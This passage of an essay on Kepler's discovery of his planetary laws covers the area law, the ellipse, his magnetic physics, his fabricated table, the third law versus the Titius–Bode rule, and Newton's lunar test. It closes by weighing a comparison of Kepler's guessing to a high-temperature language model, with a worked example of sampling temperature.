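With the equant halfway, Kepler could see that a planet's speed at the two ends of its orbit is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. A planet that turns at a constant rate around the equant has a speed proportional to its distance from the equant. At aphelion, on a circle of radius 1, it is 1 + e from the Sun and 1 − e from the equant, and at perihelion these distances are swapped. Kepler disliked the equant because he could not see how an empty point in space could control a planet. He dropped it and assumed that the inverse rule held all the way round.

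Under this rule, the time a planet spends on each short stretch of its orbit is proportional to its distance from the Sun. To find when Mars would reach a given place, Kepler cut the circle into 360 pieces and added up the distances. This was so tedious that he looked for a shortcut. Remembering that Archimedes had once divided a circle into infinitely many triangles, he replaced the sum of the distances with the area they cover. Suppose a planet has moved through an angle β around the centre since aphelion. The area swept out from the Sun is then a slice of the circle, ½β, plus a triangle, ½e sin β. The whole circle has area π, so the time taken, t, as a fraction of the period, T, is

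t/T = (β + e sin β)/2π.

For Mars at β = 90 degrees, this gives 0.265 of the period, or 182 days. A quarter of Mars's year is 172 days, so Mars spends about ten extra days on this slow stretch.

Kepler knew that the shortcut was not quite correct. Because the Sun is off-centre, its distances to the two ends of a diameter add up to more than the diameter, unless the diameter passes through the Sun. The sum of the distances is therefore slightly larger than the area implies. This hardly mattered for the Earth, because the area rule agreed with Brahe's solar theory to within 34 arcseconds. For Mars, the area and distance rules could differ by 4 arcminutes, and Kepler worked with both for a long time.

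Tao gave the ellipse first and then the area law, which matches the numbering of the laws but not the order of discovery. By Voelkel's account, Kepler was using a form of the area law about two and a half years before he found the ellipse in 1605. He needed the area law to find the ellipse, but he never stated it clearly in the *Astronomia Nova*. He did not properly state it until 1621, in his textbook, the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*.

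### From the circle to the oval to the ellipse

When Kepler applied the area law to Mars on a circular orbit, he again found errors of about 8 arcminutes (+8 minutes 21 seconds at one octant and −8 minutes 1 second at another). The calculated Mars moved too fast near the ends of the long axis and too slowly along the sides. If the orbit were narrower, Mars would have less area to sweep out along the sides and would get through them sooner. Under the area law, the errors therefore suggested that the orbit was some kind of oval.

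Kepler checked this by reversing the 687-day method. He now knew the Earth's orbit, so he used it as a baseline to triangulate Mars. Mars's orbit seemed to bow inwards by about 800 parts in 152,500, with an uncertainty of 100 to 200 parts. This was good evidence against a circle but too rough to show which oval was right.

Mars's orbit is nearly circular, only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long. If it were drawn one metre long, it would be about 4 millimetres narrower than a circle, while the Sun would be nearly 5 centimetres from the centre. Most drawings of Kepler's ellipse exaggerate the narrowing, making it look like something he could have spotted by plotting points.

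Kepler could think of no physical reason for a planet to follow an ellipse, so he supposed instead that Mars moved steadily around a small epicycle while the Sun swept it along. This gave an egg-shaped orbit, with its blunter end at perihelion. The egg was very hard to calculate with. In July 1603 he wrote to David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer, that if only the curve were a perfect ellipse, Archimedes and Apollonius would have given him all the geometry he needed. He then approximated the egg with an ellipse 858 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle. The errors now had the opposite signs, at about −8 and +7½ arcminutes.

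By early 1605 Kepler had written fifty-one chapters of his book and still did not have the orbit. The correct orbit lay between the two that had failed. Narrowing an orbit by a small fraction f, while keeping the area law, shifts the planet's calculated direction at the octants by about f/2 radians. Narrowing it by 858 parts moves Mars by nearly 15 arcminutes, which turns an error of 7 or 8 arcminutes one way into an equal error the other way. Narrowing it by half as much, 429 parts, removes the error.

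Kepler then noticed where the number 429 came from. Suppose Mars is on the circle a quarter of the way round from aphelion. Lines from there to the Sun and to the centre meet at an angle of about 5.3 degrees, and the secant of that angle (one divided by its cosine) is 1.00429. So Mars on the circle would be 1.00429 radii from the Sun, and narrowing the orbit by 429 parts brings it to almost exactly one radius. He guessed a rule for the distance r everywhere on the orbit:

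r = 1 + e cos β.

This still left the question of where to put Mars at that distance. Kepler first put it on the line from the centre to the corresponding point on the circle, which made a curve with puffed-out cheeks. He rejected it because it seemed to disagree with the observations. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the curve actually fits them to within Brahe's accuracy, and Kepler had made a mistake in his calculation. (The Tufts notes treat the disagreement as real.) He then put Mars on the line that drops from the point on the circle at right angles to the long axis. This gives an ellipse, as a little algebra shows. With the centre at the origin and the Sun at (−e, 0), Mars's first coordinate is cos β, and its second coordinate, y, must satisfy

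(cos β + e)² + y² = (1 + e cos β)².

Expanding both sides leaves y² = (1 − e²) sin² β. The orbit is therefore a circle squeezed in one direction by a factor of √(1 − e²), which is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. For Mars the squeeze is about 0.43 per cent.

The ellipse also fixed the area law, because the shortcut that Kepler knew to be slightly wrong for a circle is exact for the ellipse. Squeezing a circle shrinks all its areas in the same proportion, so the formula for t/T stays the same, and distances of 1 + e cos β, added up over β, come to exactly β + e sin β. Kepler's own proof, in chapter 59, is hard to follow. William Donahue, who translated the book into English, called it "no more than qualitative gropings". *From Kepler to Ptolemy 27* defends it, with some justice, since Kepler had geometrical versions of nearly all these steps, although his argument for how to divide up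 the orbit was confusing.

As a final test, Kepler compared the theory with 28 of Brahe's observations of Mars, made around seven oppositions. The average discrepancy was under 3 arcminutes and the largest under 6. The standard tables based on Copernicus had been wrong about Mars by almost 5 degrees in 1593. But the ellipse accounts for little of this improvement. According to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, measuring from the true Sun and correcting the Earth's orbit had already reduced errors of more than 4 degrees to a few arcminutes.

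Owen Gingerich, a historian of astronomy, went further in a lecture described in *Kepler and the Art of Astrophysical Inference*, saying that Kepler did not fit an ellipse to Brahe's observations because the orbit's narrowing is too small to fit. This is true of the triangulated distances, from which Kepler could not distinguish one oval from another. The directions were more informative, but only because Kepler combined them with the area law. Even then, an error of 2 arcminutes at an octant corresponds to about a quarter of the whole narrowing, so other curves close to an ellipse would also have fit.

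Newton later remarked that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse. That is too harsh, but Kepler's reasoning did look circular. He needed the area law to get from an oval to an ellipse, and the best evidence for the area law was that it led to such a good orbit. The reasoning was not completely circular, because his distance rule gave him a third condition. If Mars's directions are known, any two of the ellipse, the area law and the distance rule imply the third. The Tufts notes defend Kepler's use of the area law as a working hypothesis, worth adopting before anyone could test it separately because of what it let him find out.

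### Kepler's explanation, and Tao's remark that he had none

Tao told Patel that Kepler "had no explanation" for his laws and that "It was all driven by experiment". But the full title of the *Astronomia Nova* describes an astronomy based on causes, or a physics of the sky. Kepler had been looking for causes since the *Mysterium*, where he argued that outer planets take longer to go round the Sun partly because its driving force weakens with distance.

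By the time he wrote about Mars, Kepler had read William Gilbert's book on magnets (1600) and thought the force might be magnetic. He imagined that the Sun rotates, and that something streaming out from it turns with it like a whirlpool and carries the planets along. He supposed that this force spread only in the plane of the orbits, so it weakened in proportion to distance. (Light spreads in every direction and weakens with the square of the distance.) The weakening explained why a planet moves more slowly when farther from the Sun.

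It did not explain why the planet's distance changes. Kepler proposed that each planet contains magnetic fibres that keep pointing the same way as it travels. On one half of the orbit, the pole that the Sun attracts is nearer the Sun, so the planet moves inwards. On the other half, the pole that the Sun repels is nearer, so the planet moves out again. He wanted to derive his distance rule from this motion, but had trouble doing so exactly. He wrote that he had nearly gone mad trying to find out "why the planet would rather go on an elliptical orbit", until he saw that the motion would itself produce an ellipse.

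So Kepler did have an explanation for the first two laws, though it was wrong, and he used it from the start. It led him to measure from the Sun, expect the Earth to change speed, give up the equant and adopt the inverse rule that became the area law. The cover text of Stephenson's *Kepler's Physical Astronomy* stresses the importance of these "incorrect" principles in creating the first two laws. Voelkel calls them "flawed but self-consistent" and says that Kepler derived both laws from them.

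Brahe's observations ruled out the circle and the egg-shaped orbit that Kepler's physics had led him to. Without them, he might have settled on some other orbit with an equally detailed magnetic explanation. But the observations could not show which explanation was right. Fabricius eventually built a theory of Mars from traditional circular motions that produced an ellipse almost indistinguishable from Kepler's. Kepler attacked it viciously and ended their correspondence. He had been arguing that only physics could lead to the right orbit, and Fabricius's theory threatened that argument because it had no physics behind it.

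Tao is right if he meant that Kepler had no correct explanation. Kepler thought that a planet would stop unless something kept pushing it, so he made its speed proportional to the push. He refined this in the *Epitome* by applying the inverse rule only to the part of the speed that carries the planet around the Sun, not the part that carries it in or out. The part around the Sun, multiplied by the distance, is then constant. This is mathematically the same as Newton's conservation of angular momentum and equivalent to the area law. But Kepler's physics was almost the opposite of Newton's. Kepler explained the area law by a sideways push from the Sun, while in Newton's theory the law holds because the Sun pulls straight towards itself, with no sideways push.

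### The figures Kepler computed from his own theory

In chapter 53 of the *Astronomia Nova*, Kepler described how to triangulate the distances of Mars from the Sun and printed a large table of results, which he presented as an independent check on the ellipse. While translating the chapter, Donahue worked through the method to make sure he understood it, and he kept getting different numbers. He eventually realised that Kepler had calculated the distances in the table from the ellipse and the area law, the theory they were supposed to confirm, instead of triangulating them. Donahue published the finding in 1988 as *Kepler's Fabricated Figures* and called the table a fraud.

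Most other experts defended Kepler. Gingerich thought the table might have been a legitimate rhetorical flourish by the standards of the day, since Kepler could hardly persuade people to accept such a radical departure without seeming to have established it very accurately. Walter Stewart, who was helping the US Congress investigate scientific fraud, pointed out that Kepler helped invent modern science and may not have shared our standards. Donahue himself did not think much less of Kepler. He called the table a small point in the argument and said Kepler had fudged it because convincing people was difficult.

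Voelkel describes the book as carefully constructed to persuade, which makes Gingerich's reading more plausible but doesn't excuse the table. Presenting research in a different order from how it was done is different from telling readers that a number came from observations when it came from the theory. Few readers could have caught Kepler doing this, because Brahe's observations were still unpublished.

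The finding weakens one part of the case for the ellipse. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, a revised triangulation, apparently of the kind that chapter 53 describes, showed that Mars's path lay midway between the circle and the oval. Figures calculated from the ellipse cannot support that conclusion, but the errors of 8 arcminutes in opposite directions still can, because they come from Mars's directions and do not depend on the table's distances. The predicted positions of Mars also remain a real test, since Kepler compared them with Brahe's observations.

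## The third law, Bode's law and fitting a curve to six points

Kepler's first two laws describe the path and speed of a single planet, but neither relates one planet to another, which Kepler had been trying to do since 1596. In the *Mysterium* he reasoned that an outer planet takes longer to orbit because its path is longer and the Sun pushes it more weakly, so distance should account for only half of the extra time. Jupiter takes about 12 years and Saturn about 30. Half the difference is 9, and 12 + 9 = 21, so Saturn should be 21/12, or 1.75, times as far from the Sun as Jupiter. This matched the ratio he had from Copernicus, but only because that ratio was too small, and the rule was off by 5 to 11 per cent for the other four pairs of neighbouring planets.

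### The discovery in 1618

Kepler returned to the problem in 1618. That February he lost his second infant daughter in six months. He put aside the *Rudolphine Tables*, which he said required peace, and worked on the *Harmonices Mundi* (*Harmonies of the World*) instead. In the third chapter of its fifth book, which appears in INTERS's *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies*, he gave the dates of the discovery. The idea came to him on 8 March, but he miscalculated and rejected it as false. On 15 May he came back to it with a new approach, and it agreed so well with his seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations that he thought he was dreaming, or had assumed the conclusion among his premises. He did not explain what the mistake was or how the new approach worked.

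Kepler wrote that the periods of any two planets are in "precisely the sesquialterate proportion" of their mean distances, meaning that the ratio of the periods equals the ratio of the distances raised to the power 3/2. His only example in the chapter was rough. Saturn takes 30 years to orbit the Sun, the cube root of 30 is a little more than 3, and the square of that is a little more than 9. Saturn is indeed a little more than nine times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

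Tao suggested to Patel that Kepler may have highlighted this law less than the first two because he sensed, without modern statistics, that six data points called for caution. This is unlikely, because Kepler called the law "absolutely certain and exact". The one doubt he mentioned, that he might have assumed what he was trying to prove, had nothing to do with the number of planets.

It is also doubtful that Kepler gave the first two laws more prominence than the third. *The Planetary Laws*, a page from the Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften, which edits his works, points out that he did not call any of the three a law. For the first two, it quotes a remark about what the next chapter will prove and a few words from a later chapter. Kepler stated the third in one clear sentence and recorded the days he thought of it.

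Tao is right, though, that the third law takes up little of the book. It is the eighth of thirteen astronomical principles that Kepler set out before his main argument, which concerns the musical harmonies of the planets. According to Haase, in *Marginalien zum 3. Keplerschen Gesetz*, Kepler could have found these harmonies without the law and probably had a long draft of Book V before he discovered it. Kepler dated the end of the book 27 May, only twelve days after the discovery. He then seems to have reworked the third chapter to include the law and used it in the ninth, where he compared the harmonies with his old theory of the solids. Haase thought the harmonies were real, which gave him a reason to rank them above the law, but the layout of the book supports him.

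In the preface to Book V, Kepler gives himself up to "sacred frenzy", boasts of having stolen the golden vessels of the Egyptians, and says he does not mind if the book waits a century for a reader. Many writers have taken this as joy over the third law. Haase objects that the passage comes eleven pages before the law and celebrates the whole book. But Kepler also wrote there that the full sun had risen on his vision only a few days earlier, which Haase accepts is a reference to 15 May. The law was therefore part of what Kepler was celebrating, and he discussed it only briefly because he valued it mainly for what it added to the harmonies.

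### The fit

Kepler did not print a table showing how well the law works for all six planets, but one is easy to make. The distances below are his, as Newton later quoted them in the *Principia*. The periods are modern values, but astronomers in Kepler's time already knew them very accurately.

| Planet | Period T (years) | Distance a (AU) | T² | a³ | T²/a³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.2408 | 0.3881 | 0.0580 | 0.0584 | 0.993 |
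| Venus | 0.6152 | 0.7240 | 0.3785 | 0.3795 | 0.997 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.8808 | 1.5235 | 3.537 | 3.536 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 11.862 | 5.1965 | 140.7 | 140.3 | 1.003 |
| Saturn | 29.457 | 9.5100 | 867.7 | 860.1 | 1.009 |

The last column would be exactly 1 if the law and the data were both perfect. The largest departure, for Saturn, comes from an error of only 0.3 per cent in Kepler's distance.

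A modern scientist would probably plot the logarithm of the period against the logarithm of the distance. If T = kaᵖ for constants k and p, then log T = log k + p log a, so the points lie on a straight line with slope p. The best line through Kepler's six points has a slope of 1.502, very close to 3/2. Other simple exponents fit the data poorly. With an exponent of 1.4, Saturn's period would be 23 years, and with 1.6 it would be 37.

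### The Titius–Bode rule

Tao compared the third law with a later rule that also fitted six planets. He credited it to Johann Bode, but another German, Johann Daniel Titius, had published it first, in a passage he added to his 1766 translation of a French book on nature. Bode put it in a footnote to his own astronomy book in 1772. In modern units, the rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun as

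distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ AU,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, and so on. Mercury needs an exception. The sequence would give it n = −1 and a distance of 0.55 AU, which is far too large, so astronomers set n to minus infinity, which makes the second term zero.

| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
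| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

In 1772 no planet was known at 2.8 AU, between Mars and Jupiter, and Bode could not believe that the Founder of the universe had left the space empty. Kepler had felt the same, and before he thought of the solids he had tried putting an extra planet there, as Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli write in *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*.

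The rule attracted little attention at first. Ashworth (2015), in *Johann Bode*, explains that it is not hard to find a series that reproduces six numbers. Then Herschel found Uranus close to the next place in the sequence. In September 1800, the astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach and several colleagues formed a society to look for the missing planet, dividing the zodiac into 24 zones, one for each astronomer. Giuseppe Piazzi in Palermo was on their list, but nobody had yet invited him when he came across Ceres on 1 January 1801 while measuring star positions for a catalogue.

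The rule affected how other astronomers interpreted Piazzi's discovery of Ceres, though it had not led him to it. Piazzi wrote to Bode that he had found a comet. Within a week of receiving the letter, Bode had assumed the distance given by the rule, calculated a circular orbit, checked that it agreed with Piazzi's positions, and announced a planet to the Prussian Academy. Both the rule and Bode's guess seemed right. Then Heinrich Olbers found a second small body, Pallas, in 1802, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune at a distance that does not fit the rule. Tao called the rule "a numerical fluke".

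### Few planets, few choices

Tao used the failure of Bode's law to argue that Kepler had been "quite lucky", since six data points are too few to be reliable. But how much six points can prove depends on how many choices go into the curve and how closely it fits them.

Titius chose three numbers (0.4, 0.3 and 2), made an exception for Mercury and left one place empty. That makes five choices for six planets, and the rule still gets some of their distances wrong by 5 per cent. Kepler's law has no exceptions, and once periods are in years and distances in astronomical units, its only adjustable number is the exponent. Kepler's distance for Saturn alone is enough to set the exponent at 1.502, and with that exponent the law predicts the other four planets' periods from their distances to within 0.2 per cent.

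A rough calculation shows how unlikely this would be by chance. If Venus, Mars and Jupiter could each have had any period between those of its neighbours, the probability that all three would fall within 0.2 per cent of the predicted values would be less than one in a hundred million. This somewhat exaggerates the odds, because any smooth relation between distance and period would narrow the possibilities. Kepler also tried other relations first, and each attempt raised the probability of finding a fit by chance. But even thousands of attempts would not have made a fit this close likely.

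Kepler was lucky in a different way. Newton's theory gives the exact form of the law as

T² = 4π²a³/(G(M + m)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and m the planet's. Kepler's version leaves out m. This works because even Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which changes T² by 0.1 per cent, less than the errors in most of Kepler's distances. If the planets had been much heavier, their periods would have depended noticeably on their masses, which nobody in 1618 could measure.

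Kepler was also lucky to ask a question that had a simple answer. He spent far more of his life asking why the planets lie at the distances they do, the same question behind Bode's rule. He was as confident about his solids and harmonies as about the third law, so his confidence was a poor guide to which of his ideas were right.

### From moons to falling stones

Successful predictions are usually good evidence that a rule is more than a coincidence, but Bode's rule had made two by 1801. Ceres was the weaker evidence, because any fairly even spacing would put a planet near the middle of the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and the geometric mean of their distances from the Sun is 2.8 AU. Neptune was a harder test because it lay beyond the known planets. It orbits the Sun in 164.8 years, from which Kepler's third law correctly gives a distance of 30.1 AU.

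The third law also passed tests away from the Sun. In the *Epitome*, Kepler applied it to Jupiter's four large moons. Newton later had better measurements, which James Pound made with long telescopes. Seen from the Sun, the fourth moon reached 496 arcseconds from Jupiter and the third reached 282, a ratio of 1.759. Their periods are 16.689 and 7.155 days, so the third law predicts a ratio of (16.689/7.155)^(2/3), which is also 1.759. This agreement is stronger evidence than the complete list of distances that Newton printed with these measurements, because he calculated the distances of the two inner moons from their periods.

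Saturn's moons fitted less exactly. Astronomers had observed the outermost known moon at 24 times the radius of Saturn's rings, while Newton calculated 23.35 from its period. The value of T²/a³ differs between Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun because it depends on the mass of the central body, but the exponent is 3/2 in every case. The moons therefore test the exponent on bodies that were not used to choose it.

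Bode's rule never had an accepted explanation. Kepler did attempt one for the third law in the *Epitome*, but he had to assume that the planets' densities decreased with distance in just the way needed to give the right periods. Newton's explanation required no such adjustment, because the exponent in Kepler's law fixes how the force weakens with distance. If the period grows as rᵖ, the acceleration in a circular orbit, 4π²r/T², must vary as

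r/r²ᵖ = r¹⁻²ᵖ.

With p = 3/2, this is r⁻², the inverse square.

The calculation also shows how an error in p would affect the force law. Kepler's data give p as 1.502, which makes the force vary as r^(−2.004). Newton had a more sensitive test of the power. He had proved that a planet retraces the same ellipse under an inverse-square force, but that the ellipse's long axis gradually turns if the power is slightly different. With −2.004 it would turn by about 0.7 degrees in each orbit. Mars completes 53 orbits in a century, so its aphelion would move by nearly 40 degrees, far more than astronomers observed. The Moon's orbit does turn, by about 3 degrees a month, but Newton attributed this to the pull of the Sun.

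The Earth has only one moon, so the third law cannot test the force there by comparing two. Newton compared the Moon with a falling stone instead. He took the Moon's distance as 60 times the Earth's radius, its period as 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, and the Earth's circumference as 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres). If the Moon lost its sideways motion, it would fall towards the Earth. In time t it would fall half its acceleration times t², which is

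½ × (4π²r/T²) × t².

This gives 15.01 feet for one minute. Newton raised the figure to 15.09 by allowing for the Sun's pull, which slightly offsets the Earth's pull on the Moon.

At the Earth's surface, 60 times closer to the centre, an inverse-square force would be 60² times stronger. But in one second, a sixtieth of a minute, a body falls only 1/60² as far as it would in a minute. The two factors cancel, so a stone should fall 15.09 feet in its first second. Christiaan Huygens had measured the length of a pendulum that beats seconds in Paris and calculated from it that bodies there fall 15.10 feet (4.90 metres) in the first second. Newton concluded that the force on the Moon is ordinary gravity. If it were a separate force, both would act on a stone, which would fall about 30 feet in the first second.

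The agreement is closer than Newton's data could guarantee. The figures he listed from other astronomers for the Moon's distance ranged from 59 Earth radii to a little over 60, except for Brahe's lower one, which he corrected. The predicted fall varies with the cube of this distance, so a distance of 59 would have given about 14.3 feet, 5 per cent too little. The test was still severe, because it compared the fall of a stone with the motion of a body 60 times farther from the Earth's centre, and assuming an inverse-cube force would have made the prediction wrong by a factor of 60.

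### Bode's rule after Neptune

Statisticians were still arguing around 1970 about whether Bode's rule was real, according to *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997). I. J. Good compared the rule with planets placed at random and put the odds at between 300 to 1 and 700 to 1 in its favour. Bradley Efron replied that the gaps between the planets mostly widen outwards, so Good should have used random systems with the same pattern. That comparison cut the odds to 8 to 5. Efron joked that a statistician reaches "the far edge of the known world" when fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points, with three exceptions.

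Hayes and Tremaine thought Efron's comparison had no physical basis, so they tried one that did. They generated thousands of imaginary systems of nine planets at random distances and rejected those in which neighbouring planets were too close to be stable. The room a planet needs grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the star. If each planet needs a zone extending a fraction V of its distance on either side, and the zones touch without overlapping, then each planet is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the one before. Looser packing makes the pattern approximate. With a strict enough spacing requirement, the random systems fitted a Bode-like formula about as well as the Solar System does.

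The Solar System regained its advantage when Hayes and Tremaine allowed every system one empty place and the omission of up to three planets. They did not think this rescued the rule, because astronomers had devised those exceptions to suit the Solar System. They concluded that Bode's rule means only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced. Tao's "fluke" fairly describes the exact numbers in the rule, but there is probably a physical reason why a formula of that general kind comes close.

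Astronomers have since tested a looser version of the rule on planets around other stars, giving each system its own starting distance and its own ratio between orbits. In 2013, Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used this version to predict 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 of them and found five. The telescope detects planets only when they cross in front of their stars, and Huang and Bakos estimated that about 33 of the 97 should do so. Some of those may have been too small to detect, but they still called the rule's predictive power questionable. They also found a planet that Bovaird and Lineweaver had not predicted, and it made its system fit the rule much worse.

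The forecasters replied in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014) that searching only for planets likely to pass in front of their stars should roughly triple the success rate. This is reasonable, but narrowing the search this way would help almost any method of prediction.

Tests on known planets have given more favourable results. Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020), in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search*, took 27 systems with at least five planets, fitted the rule to four planets in each, and checked whether it gave the periods of the rest. They counted 21 successes, or 78 per cent. The method failed more often than it worked in each of their sets of randomly generated systems.

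However, Lara and colleagues set generous conditions for a fit. They could add empty places until the first four planets fitted well, and they accepted errors of up to 32 per cent in the period, or about 20 per cent in distance. They also generated the planets in their random systems independently, so some may have been too close together to be stable. Their test therefore shows that real planets are not scattered at random, as Hayes and Tremaine would also expect.

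Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, reached the same percentage by another method. They found a good fit in 25 of 32 systems, compared the results with 4,000 artificial systems, and called the rule strongly corroborated. They counted a fit as good if R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, was at least 0.95. This threshold is fairly easy to meet, since any list of increasing distances tends to score well. Their rule also needs a new ratio for each system, while Kepler's exponent of 3/2 is the same around every star.

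## Whether Kepler was guessing at random, as a language model might

In Patel's comparison of Kepler to a high-temperature language model, Kepler didn't need good reasons for his ideas because Brahe's observations could check them. Patel told Tao that without those observations, Kepler "would be out there just writing books about harmonics and Platonic objects". Kepler could spend twenty years testing odd relationships against the data, and only one had to work. Newton could then use that one regardless of how Kepler had found it.

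Kepler once described his own research in much the same way. In his 1604 book on optics, he looked for the law of refraction, which gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into water. He drew the rays crossing a vessel of water and supposed that some pair of lines would keep the same ratio at every angle. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, lists eleven ratios that Kepler tried, some with squares or cubes. None worked, and Kepler wrote that he had followed "an almost blind plan of enquiry" and trusted to luck. Heeffer thinks he was too modest. The right pair of lines was in the drawing, and Descartes, who called Kepler his first teacher in optics, may well have found it there.

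### What temperature does

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible continuation a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i, pᵢ is the probability of choosing it, τ is the temperature, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Mars moves in" with one of three options, and it scores "a circle" at 2, "an oval" at 1 and "an ellipse" at 0.

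| Temperature | Circle | Oval | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the chance of getting the ellipse. But no temperature makes the ellipse more likely than the circle, because temperature evens out the probabilities without changing the scores. The scores depend on the text before the blank. If that text reports that a circle misses Mars by 8 arcminutes, a good model will score the circle lower.

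A model can make many attempts in two ways. It can generate a thousand answers at high temperature, without feedback on any of them, and leave a separate program to pick out the good ones. Or it can use the result of each attempt in making the next. Patel's phrase suggests the first method, but his argument doesn't rule out the second.

### Which of Kepler's steps were guesses

The table sorts the main steps in Kepler's work by what led him to each.

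| Step | What led Kepler to it | How free the guess was |
|---|---|---|
| Flat figures, then solids, between the orbits | A classroom diagram, and a belief that God used geometry | Almost free |
| Measuring from the Sun itself | His belief that the Sun drives the planets | Guided by physics |
| Seventy trials of a circle for Mars | The size of the previous miss | Routine adjustment |
| An Earth that speeds up and slows down | The same physics | Guided, then tested |
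| Areas in place of summed distances | Archimedes, and tedium | A shortcut |
| An egg-shaped orbit | A physical model with an epicycle | Guided, and wrong |
| The distance rule behind the ellipse | Noticing the number 429 in two places | Partly luck |
| The third law | Unknown | Unknown |

Kepler guessed most freely when he asked about the planetary system as a whole. In 1599, for example, he worked out the planets' distances from musical proportions, starting with the ratio 3:4. By Heeffer's figures, this put Jupiter about 10 per cent closer to the Sun than the *Mysterium* had.

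William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher, wrote in his history of the sciences that one conviction lay behind all Kepler's "apparently so capricious and fanciful" conjectures: that some numerical or geometrical relation linked the planets' times, distances and speeds. Whewell thought this conviction was both true and sensible, and added that knowledge rarely advances without "some boldness and license in guessing". Whewell's account of Kepler is fairly close to Patel's, except that Whewell's Kepler had good reason to limit his guesses to relations of this kind.

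That range may have mattered most for the third law. According to *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), another set of lecture notes from Tufts University, Kepler had looked for a link between the planets' speeds and the sizes of their orbits since 1596, largely because he thought the Sun pushed them round. His physics had therefore given him the two quantities to compare. If he then supposed that some power of the period was proportional to some power of the distance, he had few options left. Whole-number powers up to 5 give only 19 different exponents, including 3/2. Anyone with the six periods and distances could try all 19 in a day or two, in any order, and the right one would clearly fit best. Nobody knows whether Kepler did this, but Patel's analogy suits the third law better than Kepler's other discoveries.

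The comparison fits Kepler's work on Mars much less well. His circle and the ellipse he first used to approximate his egg-shaped orbit were both wrong by about 8 arcminutes, but in opposite directions, so he could tell that the answer lay about halfway between them. He could not have worked this out from the size of the errors alone, and a model that draws its guesses independently does not use earlier errors at all.

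Kepler was partly lucky. Whewell points out that he found his mistake only by noticing that certain numbers coincided, which Kepler said woke him as if from sleep. Whewell also says that the ellipse had entered the work "only in order to simplify calculation". Still, Kepler could hardly have recognised 429 without first calculating how much too wide the circle was, and he borrowed the ellipse because its geometry was well known, which is different from picking a curve at random.

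Kepler could also check less against Brahe's data than Patel's argument assumes. The same Tufts notes explain that once Kepler had adopted the area law, he could use the observations to tell an ellipse from an off-centre circle only for Mars. Choosing the circle produces an error of 7.4 arcminutes for Mars but only about 2 for Jupiter, whose orbit is more nearly circular. If Brahe had assigned Kepler Jupiter, Kepler could have tried curves for twenty years without being able to tell from the data that he had found the right one. Venus and Mercury never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, so he could not build a stand-in theory for them as he had for Mars. He gave all the planets ellipses because he thought the same cause moved them all.

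Tao objected that Kepler had theories before he had Brahe's data, and Patel replied that Kepler found the laws only after he had the data. Both are right, but Kepler still relied on theory once he had the data. His idea of a force from the Sun led him to useful steps as well as to the mistaken egg-shaped orbit.

An idea is "high temperature" only by the standards of a particular person or model. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* traces the legend of Kepler as a half-mad mystic to Galileo, who thought Kepler's idea that the Moon governs the tides was crazy and rebuked him for it. A model trained on Galileo's opinions would have needed a high temperature to suggest that idea, even though Kepler was right.

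### Mill, Whewell, Peirce and Hanson

Philosophers were arguing about how much of the ellipse came from the data long before language models existed. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that Kepler had only described the facts. He compared Kepler to a navigator who sails all the way around a piece of land and then calls it an island, adding nothing to what he has seen except a word that sums it up. Mill credited Kepler with one real inference, that Mars would keep to the same ellipse in future.

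Whewell replied that Kepler had supplied the ellipse from his own mind, since other astronomers had seen the same separate positions of Mars without connecting them into an ellipse. He thought the mind contributes to all knowledge in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes his view that all observation is "idea-laden". He also denied that Mill's prediction was an extra step. Lugg's *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars* explains that, for Whewell, calling the path an orbit already implies a continuous line and a repeating motion.

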